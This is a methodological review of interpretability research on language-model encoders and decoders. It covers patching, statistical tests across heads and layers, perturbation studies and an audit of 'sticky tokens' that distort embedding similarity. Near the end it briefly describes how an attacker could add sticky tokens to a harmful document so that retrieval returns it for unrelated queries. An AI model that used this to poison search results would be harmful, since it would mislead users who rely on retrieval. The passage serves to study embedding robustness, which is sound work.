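They also found an effect at the gendered word before the first layer, and concluded that the gender signal is already present in the input embeddings. But the two inputs differ only at that word, so a patch there must have an effect, as it would for any word that changes the score.

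Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff traced much of the difference in score between gendered and neutral documents to a few heads in the last two layers, although in one model it was spread over more heads. Fixing these heads at their average output generally reduced the difference, but not for the pairs of documents where it was largest. In those pairs, the neutral word often appeared in the query too, as in "when is a partner too tall?". The heads evidently carry word matches as well as gender, so a head can carry a shift without being specialized in the kind of edit that caused it.

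In the averaging model, restoring a layer's attention output at single positions had almost no effect, although some of its heads mattered. In TAS-B, patching whole attention layers also showed no effect, but patching heads did. This is probably because the layer patches covered one position at a time, while the head patches covered all of them. Small changes at many positions can add up in an average, so for an averaging encoder one should patch a head at all positions first.

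The researchers used path patching to find the later heads. An ordinary patch to a head affects everything after it, so the measured recovery includes indirect effects through later layers. Path patching passes the copied value to only one later component. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) applies path patching to a cross-encoder, which reads a query and a document together and returns a score instead of an embedding.

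Both methods need many runs. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval*, considered them too hard to scale to three models and several datasets. They instead relied mainly on gradient-based attribution and on removing parts of the model, and found that information about relevance reaches the classification token only in the last few layers. This fits the patching results for TAS-B.

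### Layers that move most and layers where patches help

A layer profile could replace much of the patching if the layers with the largest distance between two runs were also the ones where a patch helps most. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) tested whether these layers match, using five decoders on school mathematics problems. They perturbed the text in six ways: typos, errors typical of scanned text, extra or missing spaces, changed capitals, speech-like spellings and homophones. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over positions and computed the cosine distance between the clean and perturbed averages.

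The profiles had two shapes. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2, the distance started large and then shrank ("spike-and-suppress"). In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, it started small and grew with depth ("late accumulation"). This growth was greater in the larger Qwen2.5 models. The average distance in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the shallowest third with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9 times with 7 billion and 4.1 times with 14 billion.

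They then took problems that a model solved in the clean version but not in the perturbed one, copied hidden states from the clean run into the perturbed run one layer at a time, and counted how many answers became correct. A full patch at all layers set the upper bound, and they trusted a model's results only if this patch fixed at least 80% of the failures.

| Model | Share of initial distance gone by the last layer | Failures fixed by a full patch | Correlation between distance and patching success across layers |
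|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 34–60% | 100% | −0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21–51% | 60% | +0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0–5% (homophones about 35%) | 90% | −0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 0–5% (homophones 38%) | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0–5% (homophones about 40%) | 67% | +0.03 |

(The paper calls the shrinking distance in the second column a "recovery rate", which is unrelated to the recovery from a patch.)

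Patches worked best in early layers, from 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and from 1 to about 8 in Llama 3. In both models, patches tended to help least in the layers where the runs differed most, with rank correlations of −0.88 and −0.72.

Labiosa and colleagues also tried to repair the models by training adapters, small sets of extra weights, in about five layers at a time. On the three models with results they considered usable, adapters in the deepest layers raised accuracy on perturbed problems by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The worst placements, in early to middle layers, lowered it by 5.3 to 7.8 points, and adapters in all layers lowered it by 8.6 to 13.6 points. Their explanation is that a patch inserts exactly the right clean state for each text, while an adapter applies one learned correction to every text and disturbs all later layers. The best place for a patch is therefore not necessarily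 the best place for a repair.

But the claim that adapters do worst in the layers where patching works best is too strong. In Phi-3.5, patches worked best in layers 1 to 8, yet adapters in the first ten layers lowered performance by only about 1 point, compared with 5.3 points for adapters in layers 10 to 14.

The anti-correlation is also less secure than it looks. It rests on only two of the five models, because the other three failed the 80% test. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only 3 to 5 independent observations. Even with five, a perfectly reversed ranking would occur by chance once in 120 times, which is hard to reconcile with their reported p-values below 0.001.

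The correlation is also hard to interpret, for two reasons. First, Labiosa and colleagues don't specify which positions they patched. If they patched the whole prompt, a patch in layer 2 would restore clean keys and values in nearly all layers, while after a patch in layer 30 every new token would still attend to perturbed ones in most layers. Early patches would then work better for any perturbation, and in a model whose distances grow with depth, this alone would produce a negative correlation. Second, the paper describes Phi-3.5's distances as largest in the early layers, where patches also worked best, so one would expect a positive correlation. A negative one is possible only if the distance drops sharply right after the start and then rises again through most of the network.

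The anti-correlation doesn't carry over to encoders because, without text generation, patching a whole layer always recovers 100%, which leaves no variation to correlate. A large distance in an encoder's layer 10 may still be only the result of a small change in layer 2. Patching a few positions or heads in each layer can test this.

### The same models in *Fragile Reasoning*

*Fragile Reasoning* also patched the same Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, along with an earlier version of Mistral. It used 60 problems per model where a harmless rewording had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The researchers restored clean hidden states one layer at a time, only at the positions where the inputs differed. This fixed 43 of the 60 failures in Llama 3, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen2.5.

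They conclude that the failures are localized in Llama 3 and spread out in the other two. The conclusion would be stronger with a full patch as a ceiling. If a rewording keeps the token count, restoring the changed positions at the input restores the clean text, so a patch in a very early layer should fix nearly everything. A result of 0 out of 60 is therefore suspicious. About half of the rewordings changed number formats, such as "$5" to "5 dollars", which can change the number or order of tokens. Llama 3 also passed the test of Labiosa and colleagues, while their Mistral and Qwen2.5 models failed it. A technical difficulty with patching Mistral and Qwen2.5 could at least partly explain both results.

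The high score for Llama 3 also needs a baseline. In another test, the researchers set the output of one attention or feed-forward block to zero, and counted a failure as fixed if this worked in at least one layer. Zeroing a feed-forward block fixed 46 of the 60 failures, slightly more than restoring clean states did, so many of Llama 3's wrong answers may flip under almost any disturbance. Labiosa and colleagues did run random patches, which fixed 20.5% of the failures in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

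Embedding similarity is easier to work with than a right or wrong answer because it changes gradually. A patch that undoes a tenth of the shift produces a small, measurable recovery, whereas in these two studies it would have counted as either no effect or a complete success, depending on how close the model was to the right answer.

### Unnatural mixtures of activations

A patched run mixes parts of two computations in a way the model may never produce without patching. After a patch at position 9 in layer 6, that position holds a state for "last", while the states at neighbouring positions already contain information from "next". Later layers may respond to this mismatch in ways that have little to do with the original shift.

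The risk is greater when the inputs are more unusual. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of perturbing a decoder's prompt: replacing a word with a similar one, and adding random noise to the word's input embedding. They found different components to be important with each method. With noise, some heads no longer attended as they do on ordinary text, and restoring the parts that normally control them only partly fixed this. They therefore recommend replacing words. For an encoder, this is another reason to use ordinary words in the perturbed text and to avoid patches that set a quantity to zero.

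Patching only one direction within a hidden state carries a special risk, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first differs between texts but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0. Let the clean state be (1, 0) and the perturbed state (−1, 0), and patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1):

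1. The part of the clean state along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5).
2. The part of the perturbed state perpendicular to the diagonal is (−0.5, 0.5).
3. Their sum, the patched state, is (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, which changes the output, even though this coordinate was 0 in both runs and so can't have caused any difference between them. Replacing the whole state would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

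### Other components that compensate

When a patch disrupts one head, later heads may compensate for part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research on decoders in which these backup components made up for about 70% of it. If the same were true in an encoder, a head responsible for half of the embedding's position along some direction would appear responsible for only 15%. A weak effect from copying a head's perturbed output into the clean run is therefore poor evidence that the head doesn't matter. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes a similar redundancy in how decoders recall facts.

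Patching the head twice measures how much later components compensate for the change. In the first patch, all later heads and feed-forward blocks are held at their stored values from the unpatched run, so the embedding moves only by the head's direct contribution. In the second, the later components are recomputed, and the difference between the two results shows how much they offset that contribution or add to it. In an encoder like T5, the last hidden state is a sum of all the components' outputs, so the direct contribution is the change in that head's term, apart from the final normalization.

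Some heads also offset the shift that other heads produce. Restoring such a head moves the embedding further from the clean one, and a group of heads that excludes it can seem to account for more than the whole shift. Negative recoveries are therefore worth keeping in the results, since they may come from real parts of the mechanism.

Patching one component at a time assumes that each acts independently, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out, but testing every combination would take far too many runs. Patching a few suspected components together requires fewer runs, and their joint effect can be compared with the sum of their separate effects, measuring each along the line back to the clean embedding. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring feed-forward blocks of a decoder together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single ones. When clean values go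 into the perturbed run, a joint effect above the sum suggests that the embedding needs several of the components at once, while one below the sum suggests that they can substitute for one another.

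## Telling a finding from noise across sentences, heads and layers

Whatever the edit, some of BERT's 144 attention maps and 12 layers of hidden states will differ a lot between two runs, so an analyst needs to know which differences would also appear in other sentences.

### Why sentences count and heads don't

*What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives a simple example of the problem. To find out whether male mice have heavier brains than females, a researcher could weigh the brains of five males and five females once each, or weigh those of one male and one female five times each. Both designs give ten numbers, but the second compares only two mice. The sample size is the number of units that the researcher assigns independently to a treatment, and measuring each unit more often doesn't increase it.

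When a researcher compares two runs that differ by one edit to a sentence, all heads and positions respond to that same edit. The sample size is therefore 1, even though BERT produces 1,728 attention rows per run for a twelve-token sentence.

The sentences should also be independent. Ten sentences from one article, or built from one template, may share whatever causes the effect, so it is safer to treat them as one group. The right unit to count depends on the claim. Five hundred sentences in which "next" replaces "last" can support a claim about that swap in that encoder. A claim about misspellings in general needs many different misspelled words, and a claim about encoders in general needs several encoders.

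### A paired permutation test

Suppose each sentence has a perturbed version and a matched control edit. Let $d_i$ be a head's attention divergence for the perturbed version of sentence i minus its divergence for the control, both measured from the clean run. If the edit under study were no different from the control, swapping their labels would give an equally likely result, and the swap only changes the sign of $d_i$. A permutation test uses this fact:

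1. Compute the average of all the $d_i$.
2. Flip the sign of each $d_i$ at random and compute the average again.
3. Repeat this B times, and count the k averages that are at least as large as the actual one.
4. Report p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any B, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains.

With few sentences, a program can try every combination of signs. Suppose six sentences have differences of 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and −0.01. Of the 64 combinations, only the actual one and the one with all signs positive give an average at least this large, so p = 2/64, or 0.031.

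*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) points out that sign flipping assumes symmetric errors. That assumption is reasonable when the analyst compares one edit with one control drawn in the same way. It may fail when the analyst compares one edit with the average of twenty controls, because single divergences can be much more skewed than averages. In that case, a better test randomly picks which of the 21 edits in each sentence counts as the one under study.

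### Testing 144 heads

If the edit and its control affected every head equally, testing 144 heads at the 5% level would give about 7 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% by dividing the level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/144 = 0.00035. Reaching this threshold takes at least 12 sentences and 2,879 random sign flips. With 11 sentences there are only 2,048 combinations of signs, so the p-value can't fall below 0.00049.

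*The Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for multiple tests, found apparent responses. The paper reproduces the mistake with a BERT whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing about sentiment. Some directions of variation in its hidden states still correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at p < 0.05.

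Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when heads behave alike, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, reports that BERT heads in the same layer often have similar patterns. One alternative is to randomly flip the sign of each sentence's differences, using the same flip for all its heads, then divide each head's average difference by its standard error and record only the largest of the 144 results. After many repeats, a head passes if its actual result exceeds 95% of these maxima. This gives the same protection as Bonferroni because a false alarm occurs somewhere only if the maximum crosses the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, notes. Flipping all heads together also preserves their correlations, so similar heads raise the threshold less than unrelated ones would.

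The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported heads, here to 5%, provided that the tests are independent or positively related. One sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{144}\times 0.05,$$

then reports the first k heads. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.0013, and all others are above 0.05. The limits for the first four are 0.00035, 0.00069, 0.00104 and 0.00139, so all four heads pass, while only the first passes Bonferroni. The procedure is a sensible way to choose heads for patching, since patching will test them again. A claim about one particular head deserves the stricter threshold.

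Heads chosen for their large effects will usually show smaller effects in new sentences, so researchers should choose heads on one set of sentences and test them on another. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) did this with GPT-2, a decoder. On 100 examples of a word-copying task, Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most damage. On 100 new examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random control sets matched the chosen five.

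Huang also tested whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The p-value was 0.078 in the first run and 0.274 in a larger one. The heads clearly affect copying, but the evidence that they specialize in it is weak.

### Why neighbouring layers are not independent

Because of the residual connection, the difference between two runs carries over from each layer to the next:

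$$\Delta h^{(\ell+1)}=\Delta h^{(\ell)}+\Delta(\text{update in layer }\ell+1).$$

Even if the layers' updates were independent and equally variable, each coordinate of the difference after layer 9 would have a correlation of $\sqrt{9/10}$, or 0.95, with the same coordinate after layer 10. For layers 3 and 12, the correlation would be 0.5. BERT's normalization rescales the sum but doesn't remove this dependence. A large distance in each of layers 8 to 12 is therefore much closer to one observation than to five. For the same reason, the layer correlations of Labiosa and colleagues are based on the equivalent of only 3 to 5 observations.

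The solution is to treat a sentence's whole layer profile as one observation. The method subtracts each sentence's control profile from its perturbed profile and randomly flips the sign of the whole difference curve. It then averages the curves over sentences, standardizes the average at each layer, and records the largest value across layers. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* describes the same method for curves from brain recordings, with participants in place of sentences and time lags in place of layers.

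Differences between layers can also distort comparisons between types of head. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compares the query weights of heads that retrieve facts from long texts with those of other heads. In Llama 2, a decoder with 1,024 heads, the retrieval heads had larger weights, with p = 0.000007 when every head is treated as independent. When Bayram shuffled the labels only within layers, p rose to 0.43. Bayram attributes the increase to dependence between heads. But shuffling within layers also preserves any differences between layers, so another possible explanation is that retrieval heads are more common in layers with large query weights.

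### Does attention divergence predict the shift?

If changed attention explains why embeddings shift, attention divergence should predict which embeddings move furthest in sentences the analyst hasn't used before. A plain correlation is not enough, because attention divergence and embedding shift both tend to grow with the size of the edit and shrink with the length of the text. With average pooling, a replaced word has a direct weight of 1/12 in a 12-token sentence but 1/48 in a 48-token sentence. Its effect on the average attention row usually falls as well.

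The test therefore compares two regressions. The baseline predicts the shift $y_i$, such as the cosine distance between the two embeddings, from the number of changed tokens $s_i$, the sentence length $n_i$ and the first-layer distance $D_i^{(1)}$ between the runs. The full model adds the attention divergence $A_i$:

$$y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1 s_i+\beta_2\ln n_i+\beta_3 D_i^{(1)}+\beta_4 A_i+\varepsilon_i .$$

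The analyst fits the baseline, with and without attention divergence, to one set of sentences and uses each version to predict the shifts in another. If the baseline of simple measures explains 55% of the variance in the new shifts, attention divergence adds little by raising this to 56%, but an increase to 75% would be substantial.

The Freedman-Lane procedure, which Winkler and colleagues describe, can provide a p-value. It fits the baseline to the new sentences, shuffles the residuals across those sentences, adds the shuffled residuals to the baseline's fitted values and refits the full model. Repeating this many times shows how large the t-value of $\beta_4$ becomes by chance. Shuffling the shifts themselves would be wrong, because it would also destroy their relationship with length and edit size.

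Attention in layer 9 also has an advantage as a predictor over first-layer distance because it is computed much later. Adding the hidden-state distance at the input to layer 9 as another baseline makes the comparison fairer.

Copies of the encoder with random weights are another baseline, since changing a token alters both attention and the embedding even in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons* reports an experiment in which simple classifiers detected sentiment better than chance from every layer of BERT, but did not do significantly better at any layer than they did on 100 randomly reinitialized copies. If attention divergence predicts embedding shifts equally well in random copies, the relationship comes from the architecture rather than from training.

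### Six perturbations in *How Perturbations Propagate*

Chan and colleagues compared several of these measures on the same perturbations, but in decoders (four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models). They took 300 Wikipedia passages of at least 128 tokens and changed 5%, 30% or 50% of the text in six ways: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms, and shuffling the tokens within a window.

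They used two output measures. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is higher when a model gives the tokens of a text lower probability. Output divergence is the share of edits needed to turn the continuation of the clean text into that of the perturbed text. The results for the smallest GPT-2 at 30% were:

| Perturbation | Output divergence | NLL (3.92 for clean text) |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.883 | 7.21 |
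| Keyboard typos | 0.796 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.577 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.569 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 5.43 |
| Shuffling | 0.387 | 6.02 |

Random characters changed the continuation most, but random tokens raised negative log-likelihood (NLL) most. When the share of random characters rose from 30% to 50%, output divergence increased while NLL fell to 6.73. The two measures probably disagree partly because NLL appears to include the perturbed tokens, and a randomly chosen token is improbable even if the model otherwise works normally.

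The internal measures again gave different rankings. CKA was lowest for random characters and typos and stayed relatively high for shuffling. The researchers also estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which nearby hidden states vary, from each state's distances to its two nearest neighbours. At higher rates, random characters and typos lowered intrinsic dimension in early layers, while random tokens raised it most.

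The six perturbations also differ in edit size, even at the same nominal rate. Replacing 30% of characters changes about 83% of five-letter words, while substituting 30% of words changes 30% of them. The rankings therefore don't show which kind of edit is most harmful for a given amount of changed text.

Accounting for a clean baseline can reverse a comparison between models. With 5% random tokens, average NLL was 0.438 higher for the GPT-2 models than for the Qwen models. The gap was already 0.592 on clean text, so the random tokens raised NLL less in the GPT-2 models.

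### Head types, entropy and recovery

Chan and colleagues then scored each of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 for four functions. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and duplicate heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy. The copying score measures how often a head's value and output matrices place an attended token among the model's top five predictions.

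At a 30% perturbation rate, induction scores correlated positively with the change in each head's attention entropy for all six perturbations, from 0.27 to 0.61. Previous-token scores correlated negatively, from −0.20 to −0.67, and copying scores correlated only weakly, from 0.05 to 0.33.

Recovery after restoring a head's clean output showed a different pattern. With random tokens, copying scores had a correlation of 0.736 with recovery of NLL but only 0.134 with entropy change. Induction scores had a correlation of −0.153 with recovery and 0.571 with entropy change. A large change in entropy is a poor guide to which heads help when restored.

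Emily Liu, a co-author, had found something similar in *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, an earlier study of GPT-2. She removed the heads whose entropy changed most. With random tokens, this had almost no effect. With random characters, removing either of two heads in the last layer brought the output closer to the clean one. With shuffling, removing the selected heads mostly made the output worse. She did not remove random heads for comparison, so it is unclear how unusual these effects are.

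The correlations with recovery pool 2,304 rows, 16 for each of the 144 heads. In a separate analysis, Chan and colleagues averaged each head's rows, then adjusted for its layer and the size of its combined value and output matrices:

| Copying score and recovery | All rows | Head averages | Adjusted | 95% interval, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, NLL | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.733 | 0.618 to 0.822 |
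| Random tokens, output divergence | 0.661 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.692 to 0.845 |
| Shuffling, NLL | 0.603 | 0.640 | 0.505 | 0.356 to 0.643 |
| Shuffling, output divergence | 0.344 | 0.572 | 0.437 | 0.285 to 0.568 |

Averaging raised all four correlations, probably because it removed noise from the individual rows, so pooling did not exaggerate the strength of the relationship. Pooling does, however, exaggerate the amount of evidence. For example, induction scores had a pooled correlation of 0.053 with recovery of output divergence under shuffling. Treating the 2,304 rows as independent would give a p-value of about 0.01, while the same correlation across 144 heads gives about 0.5. Chan and colleagues rightly claim no significance for the pooled figures.

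The adjusted intervals still come from resampling heads, so they don't show how much the correlations would change with other passages. The researchers also accept that copying heads may recover more because they influence the output more in general. The copying score depends on next-token predictions, which a sentence encoder doesn't make, so the result has no direct counterpart in one.

The comparison of adversarial tokens with random controls at the same positions is better designed. At 30%, adversarial tokens gave the smallest GPT-2 an NLL of 11.03 and an output divergence of 0.64, compared with 8.52 and 0.57 for the controls. Both measures were higher for adversarial tokens in all six models. The difference in output divergence is more informative because the search chose tokens to raise NLL.

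### What a reader needs to check the result

Where the code zeroes a head can change which heads seem important. Huang found a program that was meant to switch off one head but zeroed part of the attention block's output after $W^O$ had mixed the heads. The correct method zeroes the head's values before $W^O$. The two methods' effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads had none in common.

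A report on a comparison of two runs should contain at least:

- the exact model version, pooling rule and software versions;
- the original sentences, edits and controls, with their token IDs, the matching rule and any exclusions;
- the number of independent sentences or groups, and the order in which the analyst averaged over positions, heads and sentences;
- the formula for each distance or divergence, including the base of any logarithm;
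- the number of heads, layers, measures and edit types tested, including those without an effect, and the correction used;
- which sentences served to choose heads and which to test them;
- effect sizes for the edit and its control, with intervals from resampling sentences;
- for each patch, the quantity replaced and the point in the network, with the results of a full and a random patch;
- the code, random seeds and unaveraged results, with every row labelled by sentence, edit, layer and head.

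A reader can use the labelled rows to regroup the results by sentence and repeat the tests. Chan and colleagues' stored results don't record which random seed produced each of a head's 16 rows, so a reader can't tell from them how much the correlations vary between sets of random edits.

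## A worked audit: tokens that pull sentence embeddings together

The Romanian word "lucrarea", which pulls Sentence-T5 similarities toward 0.8, became known through a contest that used this model to score guesses at a hidden instruction. Yüksel, who finished 11th among more than 2,000 competitors, looked for a single text that would be similar to almost any instruction. A program filled ten positions from left to right. At each position, it tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one that gave the highest average similarity to a pool of instructions. After a second pass, it had found "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which scored higher on average than any natural-language prompt.

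Chen and colleagues searched systematically for such tokens and compared attention weights to explain them. Their evidence that some tokens shift embeddings is much stronger than their evidence for how the shift happens.

### Definition and search

The definition starts from u, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of single vocabulary tokens, each passed through the model as if it were a sentence. A token t is sticky if, for every pair of sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ and every way of inserting n copies of t into $s_2$,

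$$\big|\cos\big(E(s_1),\,E(s_2\text{ with }n\text{ copies of }t)\big)-u\big|\le\varepsilon ,$$

where E is the embedding model. Chen and colleagues used n = 8 and put the copies at the start, at the end or at random places. For the base version of Sentence-T5, u is about 0.8 and ε is 0.11, so every tested pair has to end up between about 0.69 and 0.91.

Testing every token on every pair would take too long, so the search has four steps:

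1. Keep only sentence pairs whose similarity is below u. The sentences come from standard similarity datasets.
2. Drop tokens that the tokenizer can't turn into text, or can't recover from that text.
3. Insert each remaining token into five sampled pairs and give it a score. The score is high if similarity rises often and by a lot, and lower if the token's meaning is already close to the sentence's. The top 2% go on.
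4. Check the definition for these candidates on all the pairs from step 1.

Step 1 tests only half of the definition of a sticky token. It checks whether a token raises the similarity of dissimilar sentences toward u, but not whether it also lowers the similarity of very similar ones. Step 2 removes more than a fifth of BERT's vocabulary, probably mostly the "##" pieces that continue a word. Misspellings produce these pieces, so the search provides little evidence about misspellings.

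The threshold ε also ranges from 0.025 to 0.209 across models. Chen and colleagues describe a rule that sets it from the spread of the candidates' results, but for six models the published value matches the standard deviation of the token similarities to four decimal places, so they seem to have used two rules. Comparing sticky-token counts between models therefore means little.

Chen and colleagues found 868 sticky tokens in 40 checkpoints (released versions of models). Most of the checkpoints are encoders, and the rest are embedding models built from decoders. Each model has between 2 and 103 sticky tokens. A token that is sticky in several models counts once for each, so T5's end-of-text marker appears 12 times. About 7% of the 868 are special tokens, and about 22% contain characters outside the standard English alphabet. The paper emphasizes these two groups, but most of the tokens belong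 to neither, and the list includes ordinary words such as "photographed", "velvet" and "human".

### Damage to search and clustering

To measure the practical effect, they added sticky or randomly chosen normal tokens to the texts of a standard embedding benchmark. The added tokens amounted to 10% of each text's length. Some of the largest differences, in both directions, were:

| Model and task | Original text | Normal tokens added | Sticky tokens added |
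|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5 base, NFCorpus retrieval | 28.64 | 28.48 | 13.65 |
| Sentence-T5 base, SciFact retrieval | 45.76 | 44.58 | 26.76 |
| Instructor-base, SciFact retrieval | 57.88 | 57.70 | 43.47 |
| Instructor-base, Biorxiv clustering | 26.40 | 18.05 | 26.05 |
| UAE-Large-V1, newsgroup clustering | 51.72 | 40.48 | 47.20 |

On NFCorpus, sticky tokens cut Sentence-T5's score by more than half, while normal tokens barely lowered it. This would be expected if sticky tokens pull every document's similarity to the query toward the same value, because a search engine ranks documents by differences in similarity. But in the two clustering rows, normal tokens did far more harm than sticky ones.

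Chen and colleagues report a paired t-test over 30 such comparisons, six tasks for each of five models. Scores averaged 2.23 points lower with sticky tokens than with normal ones, with a one-tailed p of 0.017 (a two-tailed test would give 0.034). In 7 of the 30, scores were lower with normal tokens. The test assumes that all 30 comparisons are independent, although each model contributes six. The average difference is 7.9 points for Sentence-T5 and 1.7, 1.4, 1.1 and −0.8 for the other four models. A sign-flip test that keeps each model's six differences together gives a p of 0.06, since 2 of the 32 sign combinations produce an average at least as large as the actual one. Without Sentence-T5, the original t-test gives a p of about 0.18.

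The full results cover 11 models and 16 tasks. Among the eight encoders, sticky tokens did more harm in 68 comparisons and normal tokens in 59, with one tie. Among the three models built from decoders, sticky tokens did more harm in 45 of 48. So for encoders, the evidence supports the claim that sticky tokens severely damage a few retrieval tasks, but not that they are generally worse than normal tokens. Part of the reason may be that this experiment adds only two or three tokens to a 25-token sentence, while the search that identified the tokens as sticky added eight.

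They also suggest, but didn't test, that an attacker could add sticky tokens to a harmful document so that a search step retrieves it for unrelated queries. Pulling the document's similarity to the query toward 0.8 would rank it above irrelevant documents, but not above any with a similarity higher than 0.8.

### Glitch tokens and their activations

The attention analysis closely follows earlier research on glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a language model produce wrong or bizarre text. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) asked the decoder Llama 2 to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. The paper compared these with the same number of normal tokens. The histograms of attention weights had different shapes for the two groups, and the values inside the feed-forward blocks were more scattered for glitch tokens. The Wasserstein distance between the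 groups was larger in the later layers.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a classifier on the attention weights and feed-forward values. It detected glitch tokens in five decoders with an average F1 score of 0.86. This doesn't show that those activations cause the fault, because a classifier can also use activations that only correlate with it. But the researchers also moved the feed-forward values of glitch tokens toward the range they had measured for normal tokens. This repaired about half of the glitch tokens on average, which is some evidence that the feed-forward values matter causally. They didn't change the attention weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether attention matters causally too.

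More recent work on decoders uses activations less. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, recovered a well-known glitch token from a model's output weights without running the model. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs glitch tokens by altering how the text around them splits into tokens, without changing the model's weights or code.

### What the attention analysis measured

Chen and colleagues analyzed one model, Sentence-T5 base. They took 1,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and made two versions of each, one with a sticky token added and one with a random normal token added. For every head, they extracted the added token's column of the attention map, which contains the weights it receives from each position. In the middle layers, weights above 0.4 were more frequent for sticky tokens than for normal ones. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups was moderate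 in the first six layers, then rose to its peak at layer 12.

They take this to mean that sticky tokens draw the model's attention away from the rest of the sentence, and that small anomalies in early layers compound in later ones. They call the analysis preliminary, and there are several reasons to agree.

The comparison lacks a clean run, in which the sentence is encoded without an added token. Comparing sticky tokens with normal ones sensibly controls for the effect of inserting anything. But the claim is that the sentence's own words no longer attend to each other properly, and the added token's column can't show that. The new token may have shrunk all the other weights by the same factor, and only a clean run can reveal whether attention among the original words has also changed.

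A histogram pools weights from many rows, so more weights above 0.4 need not mean more attention. For example, if a sticky token gets 0.45 from two positions and 0.01 from eighteen others, while a normal token gets 0.1 from all twenty, only the sticky token has weights above 0.4. Yet it receives 1.08 in total, and the normal token receives 2. The total matters in the last layer of an encoder that averages its token vectors.

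The pooling also makes the sample look larger than it is. With 25 tokens per sentence and 144 heads, 1,000 sentences yield 3.6 million weights. But the search found only 21 sticky tokens in this model, so any claim about its sticky tokens in general is based on at most 21 examples.

**The rise has no baseline.** If late layers have more large weights, any two groups of tokens may be further apart there. Splitting the normal tokens at random into two groups and plotting the distance between them at each layer would show how much of the rise occurs even between similar groups. Chen and colleagues found a similar curve with KL divergence, but this is weak confirmation because it comes from the same weights. Even a rise well above the baseline wouldn't show that the effect compounds across layers, since a head in layer 11 may respond to the token directly, regardless of what happened in layer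 3.

It is also unclear what the distance compares. One passage describes it as a distance between attention patterns, and another as a measure of differences in the outputs of intermediate layers. Attention patterns are more likely, because the wording about layer outputs closely resembles that of Zhang and colleagues, who used it for attention weights as well as feed-forward values. If the curve did compare hidden states, it would not be evidence about attention.

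The main example of a sticky token in this analysis is T5's end-of-text marker. The tokenizer already puts one at the end of every text, so appending another gives the sentence two. End markers are common attention sinks, especially in the deeper layers of some encoders. If Sentence-T5 behaves similarly, a few markers among the sticky tokens could produce both the large weights and the rise after layer 6. The analysis should report "lucrarea" separately and compare the added marker with the tokenizer's own.

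The marker still shifts embeddings, as the search found, but the sink explanation means that large attention weights may have little to do with the shift.

### Value vectors and the average

Chen and colleagues didn't measure value vectors, so their results can't show whether the heads take any information from the tokens they attend to. They also didn't isolate the effect of pooling, although Sentence-T5 averages over all positions, including those of the added tokens.

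Pooling alone could produce a large effect. Suppose eight copies of a token are added to a 25-token sentence and the original words' hidden states don't change. The sentence's original embedding, e, has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with another sentence's embedding. The copies' average final hidden state, m, has a similarity of 0.85 with that other embedding and 0.70 with e. If m is as long as e, adding the copies raises the similarity between the two sentences from 0.60 to 0.70. If m is three times as long, the similarity rises to 0.78. (Lengths are measured after Sentence-T5's linear projection and before it scales the result to length 1.) A token could therefore be sticky simply because its final hidden state is long.

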